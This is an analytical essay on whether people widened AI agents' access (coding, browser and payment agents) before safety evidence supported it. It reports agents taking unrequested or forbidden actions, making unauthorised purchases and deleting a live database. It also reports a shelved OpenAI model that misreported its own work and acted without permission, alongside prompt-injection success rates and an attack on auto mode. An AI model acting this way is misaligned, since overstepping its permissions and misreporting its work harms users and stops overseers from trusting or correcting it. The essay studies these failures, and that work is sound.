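OpenAI had run its own test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its target. It reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both tests' results can be right, since a model may stay within its limits in one situation but not in another. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to stress that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

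Coding agents can be sensitive to how a test describes the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four agent products in 500 harmless scenarios and counted how often they did things nobody had asked for. Claude Code never did when the instructions stated what it was authorised to do. Without that statement, it did so in 17.1% of cases, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, so the higher figure is probably more relevant to them.

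Even when researchers test many models, it is hard to estimate the risk to users from their results. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found that none reported everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up over repeated attempts. Only 23 distinguished between an agent attempting a forbidden action and succeeding. In one study that did, agents attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. Better models make fewer attempts, and sandboxes and limited permissions keep more of those attempts from succeeding. A company that can't wait for better evidence about the model can therefore make wider access safer by changing what the agent can reach.

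### The model OpenAI didn't release

If companies follow evidence, bad results should sometimes lead them to hold back a model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release it because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

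Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Both faults matter more as users stop approving individual actions, because users who read only the final report or leave the computer rely on the agent to report truthfully and to stop when it reaches the limits of its task.

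The decision was a sacrifice for OpenAI, because the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the test results seriously. It also shows why a user's good experience with one model may not carry over to the next version.

But OpenAI only declined to add a new model, and did not take access away from existing ones. GPT-6 Astra was already available when AISI published its finding on the same day. OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It later released GPT-6.2, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.

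### Which came first?

The table compares when people or companies widened access with the evidence available at the time.

| Date and change | Evidence published by then | Evidence published later |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: Cursor introduces Yolo Mode | A single line in the release notes announced the mode | May 2026: tests find coding agents taking unrequested actions |
| January 2025: OpenAI releases Operator | 23% of prompt injection scenarios succeeded | May 2025: 20% with a newer model |
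| September 2025: companies launch protocols for agent payments | Technical limits on what an agent could spend | September 2026: OpenAI reports unauthorised transactions in office tests |
| November 2025: Anthropic opens its Chrome extension to all Max subscribers | About 1% of attacks succeeded | 2026: 16.7% in a harder test of the same model |
| June 2026: a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode | Anthropic's own documentation warned against using it outside a sandbox | August 2026: 0.09% of injection attempts succeeded in this mode with newer models |
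| August 14, 2026: Claude Code begins making auto mode the default | Tests of the check, flagged sessions and 720 failed attacks | August 26, 2026: Rehberger publishes a successful attack |

Users trusted coding agents before they had evidence of safety. Many had switched off permission prompts or written very broad allow rules before anyone published how often working that way caused harm. Later injection tests were reassuring about the newest models, but users who turned off prompts in 2025 weren't using those models and couldn't have known the results. When Anthropic changed the default, by contrast, it had evidence that auto mode is safer than approving commands without reading them. That evidence doesn't establish how often auto mode causes serious harm, or show that someone who reads prompts carefully should switch.

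Browser companies published attack rates when they released their agents, and generally widened access as those rates fell. Their decisions therefore followed evidence more closely than coding users' did, though the evidence was sometimes too optimistic. Anthropic improved its extension's defences before making it generally available, but a harder test in 2025 might have justified a smaller pilot. There is too little evidence that users' own trust grew at all to tell whether it followed these results.

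Most people did not come to trust agents with payments, so there is less growth in trust to explain. Those who did let agents buy things relied mainly on spending limits, confirmations and the hope of a refund. Evidence about the agents themselves came late. In OpenAI's office tests, which it designed to tempt agents into errors, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. Adding instructions on when to ask the user reduced that to 7.4%. Replacing the model with GPT-6 Astra instead reduced it to 6.8%, and doing both reduced it to 4.3%.

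Those results support keeping the confirmation step for purchases, even with the better model. They don't show how often agents buy the wrong thing for ordinary shoppers, and neither do the order figures from Stripe and Forter, which count purchases but not mistakes. Agent payments therefore expanded largely without evidence that agents were reliable, though often with limits on potential losses.

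### Were users too cautious?

The best argument that users were justified in turning off approval prompts is that supervision can cost more than the accidents it prevents. Suppose a programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends ten minutes per session answering prompts. The prompts then cost $10 per session. If a typical accident costs $2,000 to repair, the programmer is better off without prompts as long as they would prevent fewer than one accident in 200 sessions. Someone with 750 clean sessions without prompts can rule out a rate that high. That experience is enough to justify the decision, even though it can't prove that the agent is safe.

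The case for fewer prompts may be stronger than this, because prompts prevent only some accidents. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If prompts stop the same share of accidents, the programmer would break even at an accident rate of about 3.7% per session. Manual mode may even be riskier for a programmer who approves nearly everything, because it gives up an automated check that catches a much larger share.

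People who have never used an agent may overestimate the danger because they learn about agents from descriptions, often news stories about deleted databases. In experiments by Hertwig and colleagues, people gave rare losses more weight when they read about them than when they learned about them from experience. News stories also don't give the odds. A shopper who refuses to let an agent buy a $20 item, even with a spending limit and a right to a refund, may be giving up a convenience to avoid a very small expected loss.

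This argument works when the loss is small and falls on the person who chose the risk. If an accident costs $500,000 instead of $2,000, saving $10 per session is worthwhile only if removing the prompts causes fewer than one additional accident in 50,000 sessions. Ruling out a higher rate would take 150,000 accident-free sessions, more than any individual will ever have. When an agent deletes a company's live database, as at PocketOS, much of the loss falls on customers who saved no time and had no say in the agent's permissions.
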